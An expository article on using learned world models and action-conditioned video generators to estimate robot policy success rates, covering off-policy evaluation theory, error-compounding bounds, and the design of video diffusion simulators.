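# Learned world models and video generators as evaluators of robot policies

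## Testing a robot policy inside a learned model of the world

A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. On the arms and humanoids that researchers now train to handle objects, the policy is nearly always a neural network. It takes in the latest camera images, an instruction in ordinary language, and usually the positions of the robot's joints, and it outputs an action, a short list of numbers specifying where the motors should go next. The usual way to measure how often a policy works is to run it on a real robot many times and count the successes. Since 2025, a growing number of research groups have tried a cheaper method. They connect the policy to a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action, and count the successes in the generated video.

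### Policies, rollouts and success rates

Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Engineers make a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from internet data to answer questions about pictures, and training it on robot recordings to output actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Later studies often use it as a baseline. At each step, the model takes one image and one instruction and outputs seven numbers that specify how to move, turn, and open or close the gripper. The developers divided the range of each number into 256 levels and gave each level a token in the language model's vocabulary, so the model produces a movement the same way it produces words.

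A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the starting scene to the end. Evaluators have to decide in advance what counts as success, and the threshold can be fairly arbitrary. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) counted a drawer as open at 1.5 centimetres and a cloth as folded once the fold reached a quarter of the way along the diagonal. The success rate is the share of rollouts that meet the criterion. It estimates the probability that the policy completes the task from a starting scene within a stated range, which can't be observed directly.

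A test is in-distribution when its scenes resemble the policy's training data, and out-of-distribution when they contain an unfamiliar object, background or phrasing. Success rates usually fall in out-of-distribution tests. When the test runs inside a world model, the world model's training data matters too, because a scene can resemble the policy's data but be unlike anything in the world model's. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses "nominal" only for scenes close to both. For the out-of-distribution tests, the team laid coloured cloths in the scene, added soft toys as distractions, and asked the robot to pick up objects absent from the policy's training data, such as a pink kitchen brush.

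### What it costs to test on hardware

OpenVLA is the standard example of how much work it takes to evaluate policies on real robots. According to Zhou and colleagues, comparing it with its rivals took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot setups at three institutions, and over 100 hours of human labour. People spent about two and a half minutes per rollout resetting the scene, running the policy and recording the result.

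Even with all this labour, the results are less precise than one might expect. *OpenVLA* reports 170 rollouts per policy on one of the robots, ten for each of 17 tasks. If the true success rate is p and there are n independent trials, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). *RoboLab* (2026) calculates a margin of about 30 percentage points either way for ten trials at a success rate near 50%. With a hundred trials, the margin falls to about ten points. The average over all 17 tasks is much more precise, but a developer can learn little from it about any one task.

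Comparing two policies is harder still, since both success rates are uncertain. Telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each, by the textbook formula for comparing two proportions with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) examines a case that needs more, in which a robot puts a carrot on a plate. Even an idealised test with the true gap between the two policies built in had only about an even chance of telling them apart after 200 trials each, and needed 500 to reach 80%. Manipulation studies usually run far fewer trials, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives 10 to 60 as the usual limit. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a worked example in which one policy beats another by 18 points over twenty trials each, yet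 still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse of the two.

Zhou and colleagues automated evaluation by replacing the human supervisor with a learned success detector and a second policy that resets the scene. Their robot completed about 850 rollouts of drawer tasks in 24 hours and needed a person only three times, though elsewhere they give a more cautious figure of 500 a day. After about eight hours, the motors overheated and the scores drifted, so the system now pauses for 20 minutes in every six hours. Even at 850 rollouts a day, the 60-versus-70 comparison would take around 20 hours for one task in one fixed scene.

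Developers face this problem repeatedly because a single training run produces many checkpoints (saved copies of the policy at different stages), and the last is not always the best. In a 2025 report on its world model, the humanoid robot maker 1X estimates that one checkpoint needs hundreds to thousands of trials for statistically meaningful results, and that a full evaluation across varied homes takes days to weeks. One round of training can yield dozens of checkpoints, so the company has to guess which few are worth testing in the real world.

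### Two substitutes for the robot

The older substitute is a physics simulator, a program that uses equations of motion to compute what happens in a scene engineers have built by hand. It needs a three-dimensional model of the robot and every object, values for quantities such as mass and friction, and rendered images close enough to those from the real cameras that the policy still works. Google DeepMind estimates that closing the visual gap alone can take months of expert effort. Trials in the simulator are cheap, safe and repeatable, and because it stores the position of every object, a line of code can check whether a drawer is open. Simulators have traditionally been weak at modeling soft objects. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that physics engines rely on simplifying assumptions that make them less realistic with deformable bodies, and Zhou and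 colleagues could not simulate their cloth task at all with the software they had.

A learned world model is trained on a large amount of general video, then on robot video with the matching actions. It can start from a photograph of the scene, so nobody has to model the scene by hand. The world models discussed from here on are action-conditioned video models, which generate video based on the robot's commands or poses. A model that follows only a text prompt like "the robot picks up the mug" would be useless for evaluating a policy, because it would show the mug being picked up whatever the policy did.

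Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) make the most ambitious case for this approach in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, whose system is also called WorldGym. They argue that a single learned model could in principle evaluate any policy on any task, because there are many tasks and policies but only one physical world with one set of laws. The premise is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how far it supports the conclusion, since a video model learns those laws only as far as its recordings reveal them, and current systems rely heavily on data from the setup being tested. *ProWorld* (2026), for instance, fine-tunes its model on trajectories from the particular robot and tasks before evaluating any policy, and it also requires real success rates for the same policies as a comparison.

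The model outputs only pixels, so a human or automatic judge has to decide from them whether the task succeeded. The pixels are also not guaranteed to respect physics. Mei and colleagues list objects that appear, vanish or deform impossibly among the known faults of video models.

### One trial: "put the banana in the bowl"

Google DeepMind's system simulates a two-armed robot with four cameras, one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. One of the robot's tasks is to put a banana in a bowl. A trial of this task starts with a real photograph from each camera, and these four are the only real images in it.

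The policy takes the photographs and the instruction and outputs an action chunk, a batch of 50 commands covering the next second of motion. The world model is a version of Google's Veo 2 video generator that the team trained further on robot data. It takes the same photographs and the sequence of arm poses specified by the commands, and generates the next stretch of video for all four cameras at once. The new frames should show the gripper holding the banana if the commands close it around the banana, and closing on air if they close it two centimetres to the left.

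The latest generated frames go back to the policy in place of camera images. The policy outputs another chunk of actions, the world model generates more video, and the cycle repeats until eight seconds have passed. A person watches the video and marks it a success or failure. The team repeated this for 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and the share of successes is the policy's predicted success rate.

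This is a closed-loop rollout: the policy chooses each action from frames that the world model has just produced. In notation close to that of Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, each round consists of two steps,

a = π(o, s, l)  and then  o′ ~ M(o, s, a, l),

where π is the policy, M the world model, o the images so far, s the state of the robot's joints, l the instruction, a the action and o′ the predicted images, which join o for the next round. The joint state needs some care, because a video model returns no joint readings. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *PiL-World*, fill the gap by taking the last commanded position as the new one. That is reasonable so long as the arm gets where the command sends it, and less so if something is in the way.

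Each round builds on the output of the one before, so mistakes accumulate. An eight-second trial is short; the tests in *ProWorld* take about 25 rounds per task on one robot, and more than 80 for most tasks in another set. Suppose, for illustration, that each round had an independent 1% chance of ruining the video beyond recovery. A trial of 8 rounds would then stay intact 92% of the time, one of 25 rounds 78%, and one of 80 rounds 45%.

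### Action replay

A simpler test, action replay, does not run the policy inside the world model. Researchers take the recorded actions from an earlier rollout, feed the whole sequence to the world model, and check whether the generated video ends as the original rollout did. Researchers often call this open-loop evaluation. *Hydra-0* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates policies this way, fixing the gripper's complete recorded motion before generation begins.

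A world model's errors affect a replay of recorded actions differently from a closed-loop trial. Suppose a real robot is putting a banana in a bowl and its gripper misses at first. The miss is visible in the camera images, so the policy tries again and succeeds. In a replay, the arm makes the second attempt no matter what the generated video shows. If the world model wrongly put the banana in the gripper the first time, the arm will still open and reach down again. In a closed loop, the same error would lead the policy to carry the banana straight to the bowl, and the trial would continue along a path that never occurred on the real robot.

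Replay is therefore the cleaner test of the world model. Real and generated videos share the same actions, so researchers can compare them frame by frame, and Quevedo and colleagues base their accuracy measures on this comparison. Closed-loop trials don't allow it, because different world models can lead the same policy into different sequences of actions, as *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) points out. But replay needs a finished rollout, so on its own it cannot replace the trials that developers want to avoid. It also doesn't show whether a policy would behave normally on generated images. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that many world models look strong in open-loop tests and deteriorate sharply in closed-loop ones, so a good replay result is encouraging but rather weak evidence about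 closed-loop use.

### Four questions to put to a score

To check a world model's scores, researchers run the same policies from matching starting scenes in a reference environment, ideally with the real robot. Several studies use a physics simulator instead, which is cheaper but shows only that the world model can imitate the simulator. Yu and colleagues complain that researchers in this field repeatedly use evidence suited to a modest claim to support a bolder one. The evidence needed depends on how the score will be used, and at least four uses need to be distinguished.

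A team choosing among checkpoints needs only their correct order. If three policies succeed on the real robot 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, and a world model estimates 40%, 30% and 20%, each estimate is half the real rate, but the team would still pick the best policy. Evidence that a world model ranks policies correctly should come from policies with known real success rates, preferably including some with similar rates, since almost any evaluator can tell an excellent policy from a hopeless one.

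*How good is it?* Someone deciding whether a policy is ready for a warehouse needs to know the 80% success rate itself, and the same imaginary world model would mislead them badly. For this decision, the gap in percentage points between predicted and real success rates matters, not agreement in ranking, and the gap has to stay small in new scenes.

Developers need to know how a policy fails so they can fix it. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot collecting laundry. In the reference environment, the robot grasps the cloth and drops it, while in the generated video it reaches for the basket instead. Both rollouts count as failures, so the success rates match, but a developer who trusted the video would work on the policy's choice of target when the real problem is its grip. Testing for this mismatch means labelling the failures in both environments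 and comparing the labels, which takes far more work than counting successes.

A policy can complete its task and still cause damage. In one of Google DeepMind's test scenes, the robot is told to close an open laptop that has a pair of scissors lying on it. A policy that simply obeys would be scored as successful but might break the screen. Such harmful outcomes may be rare in ordinary test scenes, so an accurate average over those scenes gives little information about them. Researchers have to construct dangerous scenes deliberately and then confirm the model's predictions on a real robot with props, which limits how many cases they can check.

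## Estimating a policy's value from logged data

Long before they had video models, researchers were estimating how well a policy would do without running it. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn behaviour from rewards, this is called off-policy evaluation. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) defines it as estimating the value of a target policy from historical data that another policy generated. For instance, a hospital with records of the doses its doctors chose may want to know how patients would have fared under a different rule. One family of methods learns a simulator from such records and runs the new policy inside it. The world-model evaluators of 2025 and 2026 developed from these methods and share their mathematics and weaknesses.

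### Value as expected return

At each step t of a trial, the environment is in some state sₜ, the policy takes an action aₜ, and the step yields a reward rₜ. The return is the sum of the rewards. A policy's value is its expected return, the average over all the trials it might produce:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ ranges from 0 to 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the only reward is a 1 for completing the task, the policy's value is its success rate. But in *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a policy that succeeded in 84% of trials on one set of simulated tabletop tasks had a value of only 0.237 at γ = 0.99, because a success on the 127th step, for example, counts for 0.28.

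### Three estimators

Importance sampling reweights the logged trials so that they stand in for trials of the target policy. The probability of a whole trial is a product: the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability of each action, and the environment's probability of each next state. When we divide this product for the target policy π by the same product for the logging policy μ, everything about the environment cancels. What remains is a weight for each trial,

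w = [π(a₀|s₀) / μ(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × …

and the estimate is the weighted average of the n logged returns, V̂ = (w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ) / n. It needs no knowledge of physics, and it is right on average so long as the logging policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy would.

The variance of the weight can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose each step offers two actions, left and right. The logging policy picks each half the time, and the target policy picks left 60% of the time. Each factor in the weight is then 1.2 or 0.8, and its average square is 1.04. Because the factors multiply, the variance of the weight after H steps is 1.04ᴴ − 1. That is about 6 after 50 steps and about 330 million after 500, which is roughly the length of the real block-stacking trials in *RoboFQE*. A few rare trials with very large weights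 then dominate the estimate, even though the two policies are fairly similar.

Robot datasets also rarely include the probabilities μ, because they mix actions from human operators, scripted controllers and old versions of the policy. In *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021) trained a network to imitate the logged actions and used its probabilities in place of μ, which adds another source of error.

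Fitted Q evaluation avoids the long product. It learns a function Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the target policy from then on. This function has to agree with itself from one step to the next:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π(s′).

For each logged transition from s to s′, the evaluator finds the action a′ that the target policy would take at s′, computes the right-hand side with the current Q, and adjusts the network towards the result. In a task that gives a reward only at the end, value spreads backwards through the log: the last transition of a successful trial gets a 1, then the transition before it gets nearly as much. The estimate is the average of Q over the starting states, using the action the policy would take in each. This doesn't require running the policy. But if nobody took a′ anywhere near s′, the value Q gives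 it is a guess, and the next round of fitting uses that guess.

The model-based estimator learns the dynamics. A network learns from the logged transitions to predict the next state and reward, p̂(s′, r | s, a). The evaluator then starts from a logged initial state, draws an action from the policy and a next state from the model, repeats this for H steps, and averages the simulated returns over n such rollouts:

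V̂ = (1/n) × Σᵢ (r̂ᵢ₀ + γr̂ᵢ₁ + γ²r̂ᵢ₂ + …)

With camera images in place of states, this is essentially a closed-loop trial in a world model. As Zhang and colleagues point out, one trained model serves every policy, while fitted Q evaluation needs a new Q for each. Extra rollouts are also easy to generate, but they reduce only the sampling noise. If the model makes the robot drop things too often, the estimate will stay wrong however many rollouts are run.

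### How a one-step error grows

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in that number. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a short proof for trials of fixed length.

Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, let a trial last H steps, and leave out the discount. Suppose that, from any state, the model puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. Suppose also, for now, that it predicts rewards perfectly. Write Vₕ(s) for the true expected reward from step h onwards and V̂ₕ(s) for the model's version. Then

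Vₕ(s) = r(s) + the average of Vₕ₊₁ over the real next states,

V̂ₕ(s) = r(s) + the average of V̂ₕ₊₁ over the model's next states.

Subtract one from the other and the rewards cancel. The difference has two parts. One is the error already present in V̂ₕ₊₁. The other comes from averaging over the wrong next states: a share δ of the probability is misplaced, and each misplaced bit can cost at most all the reward still to come, H − h − 1. So

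error at step h ≤ error at step h + 1 + δ(H − h − 1).

Adding these up from the last step back to the first gives δ × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)), or

|V − V̂| ≤ δH(H − 1)/2.

Reward predictions that are off by up to ε add up to another εH. The square appears because a longer trial has more steps at which the model can go wrong, and each early mistake affects more later steps.

The two-state example that Lobel and Parr use to test the bound can be pictured as a robot holding a cup. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it holds the cup. The real robot never drops it, but in the model the cup slips with probability 0.01 at every step and then stays on the floor.

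| Steps | True return | Error in the model's return | Simulation-lemma bound | Error in the rate of "still holding it at the end" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 10 points |
| 50 | 50 | 10.5 | 12.25 | 39 points |
| 100 | 100 | 36.6 | 49.5 | 63 points |
| 500 | 500 | 400.7 | 1,247.5 | 99 points |

Going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies the error in the return by 24, which is close to five squared. At 500 steps the bound is useless because it exceeds 500, the largest possible error. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the recursion, which keeps adding misplaced probability at every step even after all of the probability has been misplaced. They instead track the overlap between the real and simulated distributions. In the worst case the overlap shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ per step, and the bound becomes H − (1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ)/δ. The error in the cup example equals this bound.

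The last column matters most for robots. When only the outcome counts, a wrong turn can lose at most one success, however early it happens. By the same overlap argument, the error in the success rate is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ, which is never more than δH. The often-quoted quadratic growth applies to rewards that accumulate along the way, whereas the bound for a success rate grows roughly in proportion to episode length and then levels off near 1. Even so, a 1% error per step can shift the success rate by 39 points over 50 steps.

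These are all worst cases, because they assume that every error pushes in the same direction, and in practice some will cancel. They also concern the value of a single policy. A model that wrongly predicts a dropped cup equally often for every policy could still rank the policies correctly.

### Accurate only where the data lie

The derivation assumed that δ holds in every state the policy might reach. Training can't guarantee this, because developers can measure the model's error only on transitions in the log. A policy that behaves differently from the logging policy will visit different states (distribution shift), where the model must extrapolate. For example, a log of skilled demonstrations may not include what happens after a fumbled grasp, but a mediocre policy will fumble often.

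Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, put both sources of error into one bound. Let εₘ be the model's error on the logged data, and let ε_π be the largest difference, over all states, between the action probabilities of the new policy and the logging policy. Then

true return ≥ model return − [2γR(εₘ + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4Rε_π/(1 − γ)],

where R is the largest possible reward and 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon. Try it with a model that is flawless on the log (εₘ = 0), a policy that differs from the logging policy by just 1%, R = 1 and γ = 0.99. The bracket comes to 400, when the highest possible return is 100. Taken literally, the theory gives no reason to use a learned model at all, and Janner and colleagues say as much about their own first version of the analysis.

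In the paper's experiments, the model's error rose as the policy moved away from the logging policy, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data. Networks evidently generalise somewhat beyond their data, which the bound does not account for. How far they generalise has to be measured for each model and each kind of policy.

### Short rollouts and penalties

The best-known remedies come from work on training policies inside learned models, where the danger is greater because training favours policies that exploit the model's errors. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), introduced by Janner and colleagues, starts each rollout from a real logged state and runs it in the model for only k steps, so errors have little time to build up. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though keeping them at a single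 step preserved much of the benefit. The model was still fairly accurate over 200 steps, but training on rollouts of that length worked less well, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate to be useful.

This remedy doesn't carry over easily to evaluation. A policy can learn from short branches, but a one-second branch usually ends well before it's clear whether the banana ends up in the bowl, which is the result an evaluation has to measure. Something like a Q function would be needed to estimate the return from the rest of the episode, and that brings back the problems of fitted Q evaluation.

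The other remedy is to subtract something from the score wherever the model is doubtful. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error for that state and action, and λ converts this error into lost return. They prove that a policy's return under the penalised reward is never higher than its true return. So the score becomes a guaranteed minimum, on condition that u really is an upper limit. In their working system it is a heuristic based on the variance that the learned model predicts, and a network can be confidently wrong.

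*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides states and actions into known and unknown. As soon as a simulated trial enters the unknown part, it moves to an absorbing state called HALT, where every further step receives a penalty κ. Again, the return in the altered model is approximately a lower limit on the real return. In practice, according to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the trial ends when several separately trained models make very different predictions of what comes next. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and come back to familiar states.

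The lower limit can be too low to help someone decide whether to deploy a robot. Suppose a task gives reward only for success, so that λ can be 1, and u is 0.01 at each of 50 steps. A policy that succeeds in 90% of simulated trials then has a guaranteed success rate of only 40%. Penalties can also put a good policy below a worse one, because the good policy loses more points if its actions differ more from those in the log.

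### The 2021 benchmark

By 2021 there were many estimators but no common test. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced one, which uses three measures to compare the estimates with the true values of a set of policies. Absolute error is the average gap between a policy's estimated and true values. Rank correlation measures how closely the ranking by estimated value matches the ranking by true value, from −1 to 1. Regret@k is the value lost by choosing only from the k policies with the highest estimates. It equals the true value of the best policy in the whole set minus the true value of the best policy among those k.

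Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time on the real robot, and an evaluator estimates their success rates at 50%, 55% and 30%. The average absolute error is 15 points and the rank correlation is 0.5. A developer who picks the top-rated policy gets the one that succeeds 60% of the time, so regret@1 is 20 points. If the developer instead tests the top two on the real robot, they find the best policy, so regret@2 is zero.

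Zhang and colleagues used this protocol to test a better dynamics model, an autoregressive one that predicts the numbers describing the next state one at a time, each conditional on those before it. This lets it represent joints that move together, whereas the standard design predicted all the numbers at once, as if their errors were independent. They tested it on nine simulated tasks, with 40,000 to 3 million logged transitions and states of 5 to 67 numbers.

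Importance sampling had a median rank correlation of −0.17, worse than ranking the policies at random. The standard dynamics model reached 0.64, below fitted Q evaluation. The autoregressive model had the best median on all three measures. Compared with the standard model, it raised the rank correlation from 0.35 to 0.90 for a running humanoid and cut the absolute error from 13.6 to 4.6 for a running cheetah.

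The models failed badly on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On a task in which a finger turns an object, the autoregressive model's rank correlation was a respectable 0.57, but its normalised regret@5 was 0.63, against 0.10 for the better version of fitted Q evaluation. This means that none of the five policies it ranked highest was really good. Its ranking correlated negatively with the truth on only one task, inserting a ball, which was one of only two tasks with a manipulator arm. On the other, inserting a peg, the standard model's rank correlation was −0.56.

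Zhang and colleagues also found that models with lower prediction error on held-out data generally gave more accurate value estimates, but among the weaker models prediction error was a poor guide to that accuracy. Frame quality may therefore be a poor basis for choosing a video model as an evaluator.

### From states to images

Quevedo and colleagues' formulation accounts for three differences between robot evaluation and these benchmarks. A robot has camera images rather than a list of positions and velocities, its data come from many tasks, and a generated video has no reward function.

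Images leave out information, such as the weight of a mug or what is behind the gripper, so the model needs a history of frames, o, to predict the next ones. Images also make the bound less useful. δ is the share of probability placed on wrong outcomes, and if every pixel matters, even a frame that is very slightly too bright counts as wrong. δ is then close to 1 at every step, and the bound is too loose to be useful. Yu and colleagues consider a distance that treats small differences as small, but it works only if value changes smoothly with the state, which they say is generally impossible to verify. This assumption looks doubtful for a gripper closing on the rim of a cup, because a few millimetres decide whether the grasp succeeds.

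The argument shifted towards models because policies had to be evaluated on a range of tasks. Quevedo and colleagues concede that for a single task, the dynamics can be harder to learn than the policy's value, and that errors compound in simulated rollouts. That was a good reason to prefer methods like fitted Q evaluation. But they argue that because all tasks share one physical world, data from any task can improve the same model, whereas a Q function learned for one policy and one set of rewards is little help with others.

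Researchers still use the older approach. Deng and colleagues gave fitted Q evaluation a pretrained vision network and compared it with three video world models. In one test, a simulated robot had to complete five tasks in a row, and it actually completed 4.32 on average. Fitted Q evaluation estimated 3.61, while the world models estimated between 1.04 and 1.59. The most accurate world model matched the true 96% chance of completing the first task, but it gave a 51% chance of completing the first two, when the true figure was 91%, and a 10% chance of completing the first three, when the true figure was 87%. Its estimates fell faster than a constant error per step would produce. Presumably each flawed frame takes the model further from its training data, where its next error is larger, so compounding errors and distribution shift worsen each other.

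The gap was much smaller on a real arm stacking blocks. The average relative error was 7.5% for fitted Q evaluation and 10.3% for the best world model, but the test covered only three policies, and the margins of error were wide and overlapping. Deng and colleagues also had logged data for the tasks they tested, and they do not claim that their method can rank policies on tasks missing from the log. A shared world model should have the advantage on unfamiliar tasks and scenes, so the comparison is stronger evidence against long generated trials than against shared models.

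With no reward function to call on, Quevedo and colleagues estimate the value as

V̂(π) = E[R̂(o₀, …, o_H, g)],

where g is the instruction and R̂ is a vision-language model that looks at frames from the generated video and decides whether the robot did as instructed. Fitted Q evaluation often needs a judge as well, because robot logs seldom record whether a trial succeeded. The one that Deng and colleagues used agreed with the simulator 97.4% of the time after training on the simulated tasks, but with human labels only 83.3% of the time on the real robot, where it had no such training.

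## How the video model turns actions into a simulated trial

Most of the video models in these evaluators are latent diffusion models, a design also used in commercial video generators. They work on compressed versions of frames and produce new ones by gradually removing noise. To turn such a model into a robot simulator, developers have to add the robot's actions as an input and make the model continue a video far beyond the length of its training clips.

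### One round of generation

In each round, an encoder first compresses the latest camera images into small grids of numbers called latents. The encoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to shrink an image and then rebuild it. Quevedo and colleagues took theirs from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 and applied it to frames of 256 by 256 pixels. Working on latents saves a lot of computation, but any detail the encoder drops is unavailable to the rest of the system.

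The world model then receives the policy's latest actions, one for each frame it has to generate, and begins with random noise in place of the new latents. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, describe the denoising with a simple formula. If x is the true latent of the next frame and ε is pure noise, then a partly noisy version is

xₜ = tε + (1 − t)x,

where t runs from 1 (only noise) to 0 (the clean frame). A network v estimates the direction ε − x from the noisy latent, the earlier frames h and the action a. One denoising step of size Δ then gives

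x′ = xₜ − Δ · v(xₜ, t, h, a).

If one number in the latent has a true value of 0.8 and starts at −0.4, the exact direction from the true value to the starting value is −1.2. Four steps of 0.25 against that direction take the number through −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.8. A single step would be enough if the network's estimate were exact. But from pure noise the network can predict only an average of all the frames that might come next, so the model takes several steps and estimates the direction again at each one. Systems use 4 to 50 steps per frame, and the running time is roughly proportional to the number of steps.

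The decoder, the other half of the autoencoder, turns the finished latents back into images. The policy takes these images and outputs its next actions. The new frames also join the world model's context, and the oldest frames drop out. Ctrl-World, an earlier robot world model that several groups have built on, keeps the latest six frames in this sliding window and generates five new ones per round.

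### What to supply as the action

The simplest choice is to give the network the robot's command as a list of numbers. Quevedo and colleagues compared this with writing the numbers as text and giving the network a language model's internal representation of that text, a format that could in principle cover any robot. They tested both in a toy world of moving blocks, each steered by a two-number velocity. The language-model version reproduced the motion of one block perfectly, but with three blocks it lost precision over longer rollouts, while the raw numbers stayed accurate. They show this in example videos and give no error figures, but the result is unsurprising, since small errors in velocity add up to a growing error in position.

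A video model can use raw action numbers from many policies only if the policies share a command format. Otherwise, the same list of numbers might specify joint speeds on one robot and a gripper displacement on another. Quevedo and colleagues trained on data from nine robots whose commands they could convert to a common format.

Google DeepMind's Veo system represents actions as robot poses, and RoboWorld represents them as the gripper's position in space. When a policy outputs joint velocities, RoboWorld converts them with a small adapter. One world model can then evaluate any policy whose commands engineers can convert into poses. But a conversion error will look like the policy's mistake.

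*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Policy2Vec. It takes the vectors inside the policy network just before the stage that turns them into motor commands, and adds these vectors, instead of the final commands, to the video model's representation of the instruction. Li and colleagues argue that the vectors contain more information about what the robot is about to do. With Policy2Vec, predicted and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.94. This statistic runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Two alternatives that sorted the actions into discrete categories had correlations of −0.86 and −0.33. Li and colleagues did not test raw numbers or poses, so the result is mainly evidence against coarse categories.

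Policy2Vec also ties the world model to particular policies. A vector from one policy network has no shared meaning in another, and even the same policy's vectors change during training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their video model on vectors from finished policies, and they acknowledge that undertrained checkpoints produce different vectors, which degrade the video. An early checkpoint may therefore score badly because its vectors are unfamiliar, even if its motions are good. This would often still rank checkpoints correctly, but a new and better policy could also score badly because its vectors are unfamiliar. WorldEval does not describe feeding the generated frames back to the policy, so its trials appear to be closer to action replay than to closed-loop rollouts.

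### Several cameras and a short memory

Many policies use two or more cameras, and the generated views have to agree. If the overhead view shows the gripper holding a cup and the wrist view shows an empty gripper, the policy receives images that no real scene could produce. To keep the views consistent, Jeon and colleagues tile the three camera images in a two-by-two grid and treat the grid as a single frame, so the network generates all the views together. Wrist views are still the hardest to generate, because the camera moves with the arm and the whole picture changes at every step.

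The model also has to keep objects consistent while they are out of sight. In closed-loop trials, RoboWorld's window holds 77 frames, or about five seconds of video, but the trials last 30 seconds. If the arm hides a mug for longer than the window covers, no frame in the window shows the mug, and the model may generate a different one when the arm moves away.

Ma and colleagues gave their model GigaWorld-1 a longer memory. It keeps the first frame of the trial as an anchor throughout, along with short-, medium- and long-range summaries of what has happened since. The anchor stops colours and objects from drifting from their original appearance. The model also renumbers the frames in each round, because a network trained only on short clips performs badly with frame numbers that weren't in its training data.

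Memory can also make a model less responsive to new prompts. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the left arm moves to a set position and then the right arm puts a towel in a box. Memory kept the background from jumping around, but when the text prompt changed abruptly, the model tended to continue the first subtask. They fixed this by blending gradually from one prompt to the next.

### Blocks, causal attention and separate noise levels

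The world model built by Quevedo and colleagues generates a block of frames for a block of actions, then slides the window forward. They found that errors accumulate quickly when the model generates one frame at a time, because every frame builds on the last, and that denoising a long stretch from scratch is slow. The user can adjust the block length to suit the policy, since some policies output one action at a time and others output dozens.

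Within a block, the network's attention layers determine which frames can influence which. Standard video generators let every frame draw on every other, including later ones, while causal attention limits each frame to itself and earlier frames. A causal model can therefore store and reuse its intermediate results for past frames, which a standard generator has to recompute. In Jeon and colleagues' tests with four denoising steps, their causal model generated 15.3 frames per second, compared with 5.7 for Ctrl-World, which uses the standard design.

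Ordinary diffusion training adds the same amount of noise to every frame in a clip. This suits a model that generates whole clips, but a world model has to combine finished past frames with future frames that are still noise. Diffusion forcing instead trains the network with a separate random noise level for each frame. The network learns to denoise a frame however noisy its neighbours are, so it can continue from a clean past. Training also exposes it to imperfect context, because the earlier frames are often noisy.

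### Why generated trials drift

Even so, long rollouts deteriorate. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) shows a bowl generated by Ctrl-World dissolving into a blob within seconds. The cause is a mismatch between training and use, known as exposure bias. The model is trained to predict the next frames from real earlier frames, but in a rollout it predicts them from frames it generated itself, which contain small errors of a kind that never occurred in training. Its predictions from these frames are less accurate, so each round of frames is worse than the last, and errors build up faster than they would at a fixed error rate per step. Bardhan and colleagues point out that more recordings of the same kind won't solve the problem, because real recordings never contain the model's own mistakes.

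Jeon and colleagues identify two problems with the obvious remedy, which is to train the model on its own output. It is slow, because the frames have to be generated one after another, and it can teach the model the wrong physics. Suppose that in a recording the gripper closes on a mug and lifts it, but in the model's version the gripper has drifted two centimetres to the left. If the training target is still the recorded next frame, the model learns that a gripper closing on air can lift a mug.

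Step Forcing keeps the training frames close to the real ones. It takes a real clip and adds noise to each frame at one of the four levels the model uses during generation. The network then performs a single denoising step on every frame, so the resulting frames contain its own slight errors. It has to predict the clean originals using these frames as context. The gripper and mug stay roughly where they were in the recording, and the computer can process all the frames in parallel. In a random share of cases (half, in a small test), training skips the network's denoising step and uses the noisy real frames as context, to keep the link between action and result accurate.

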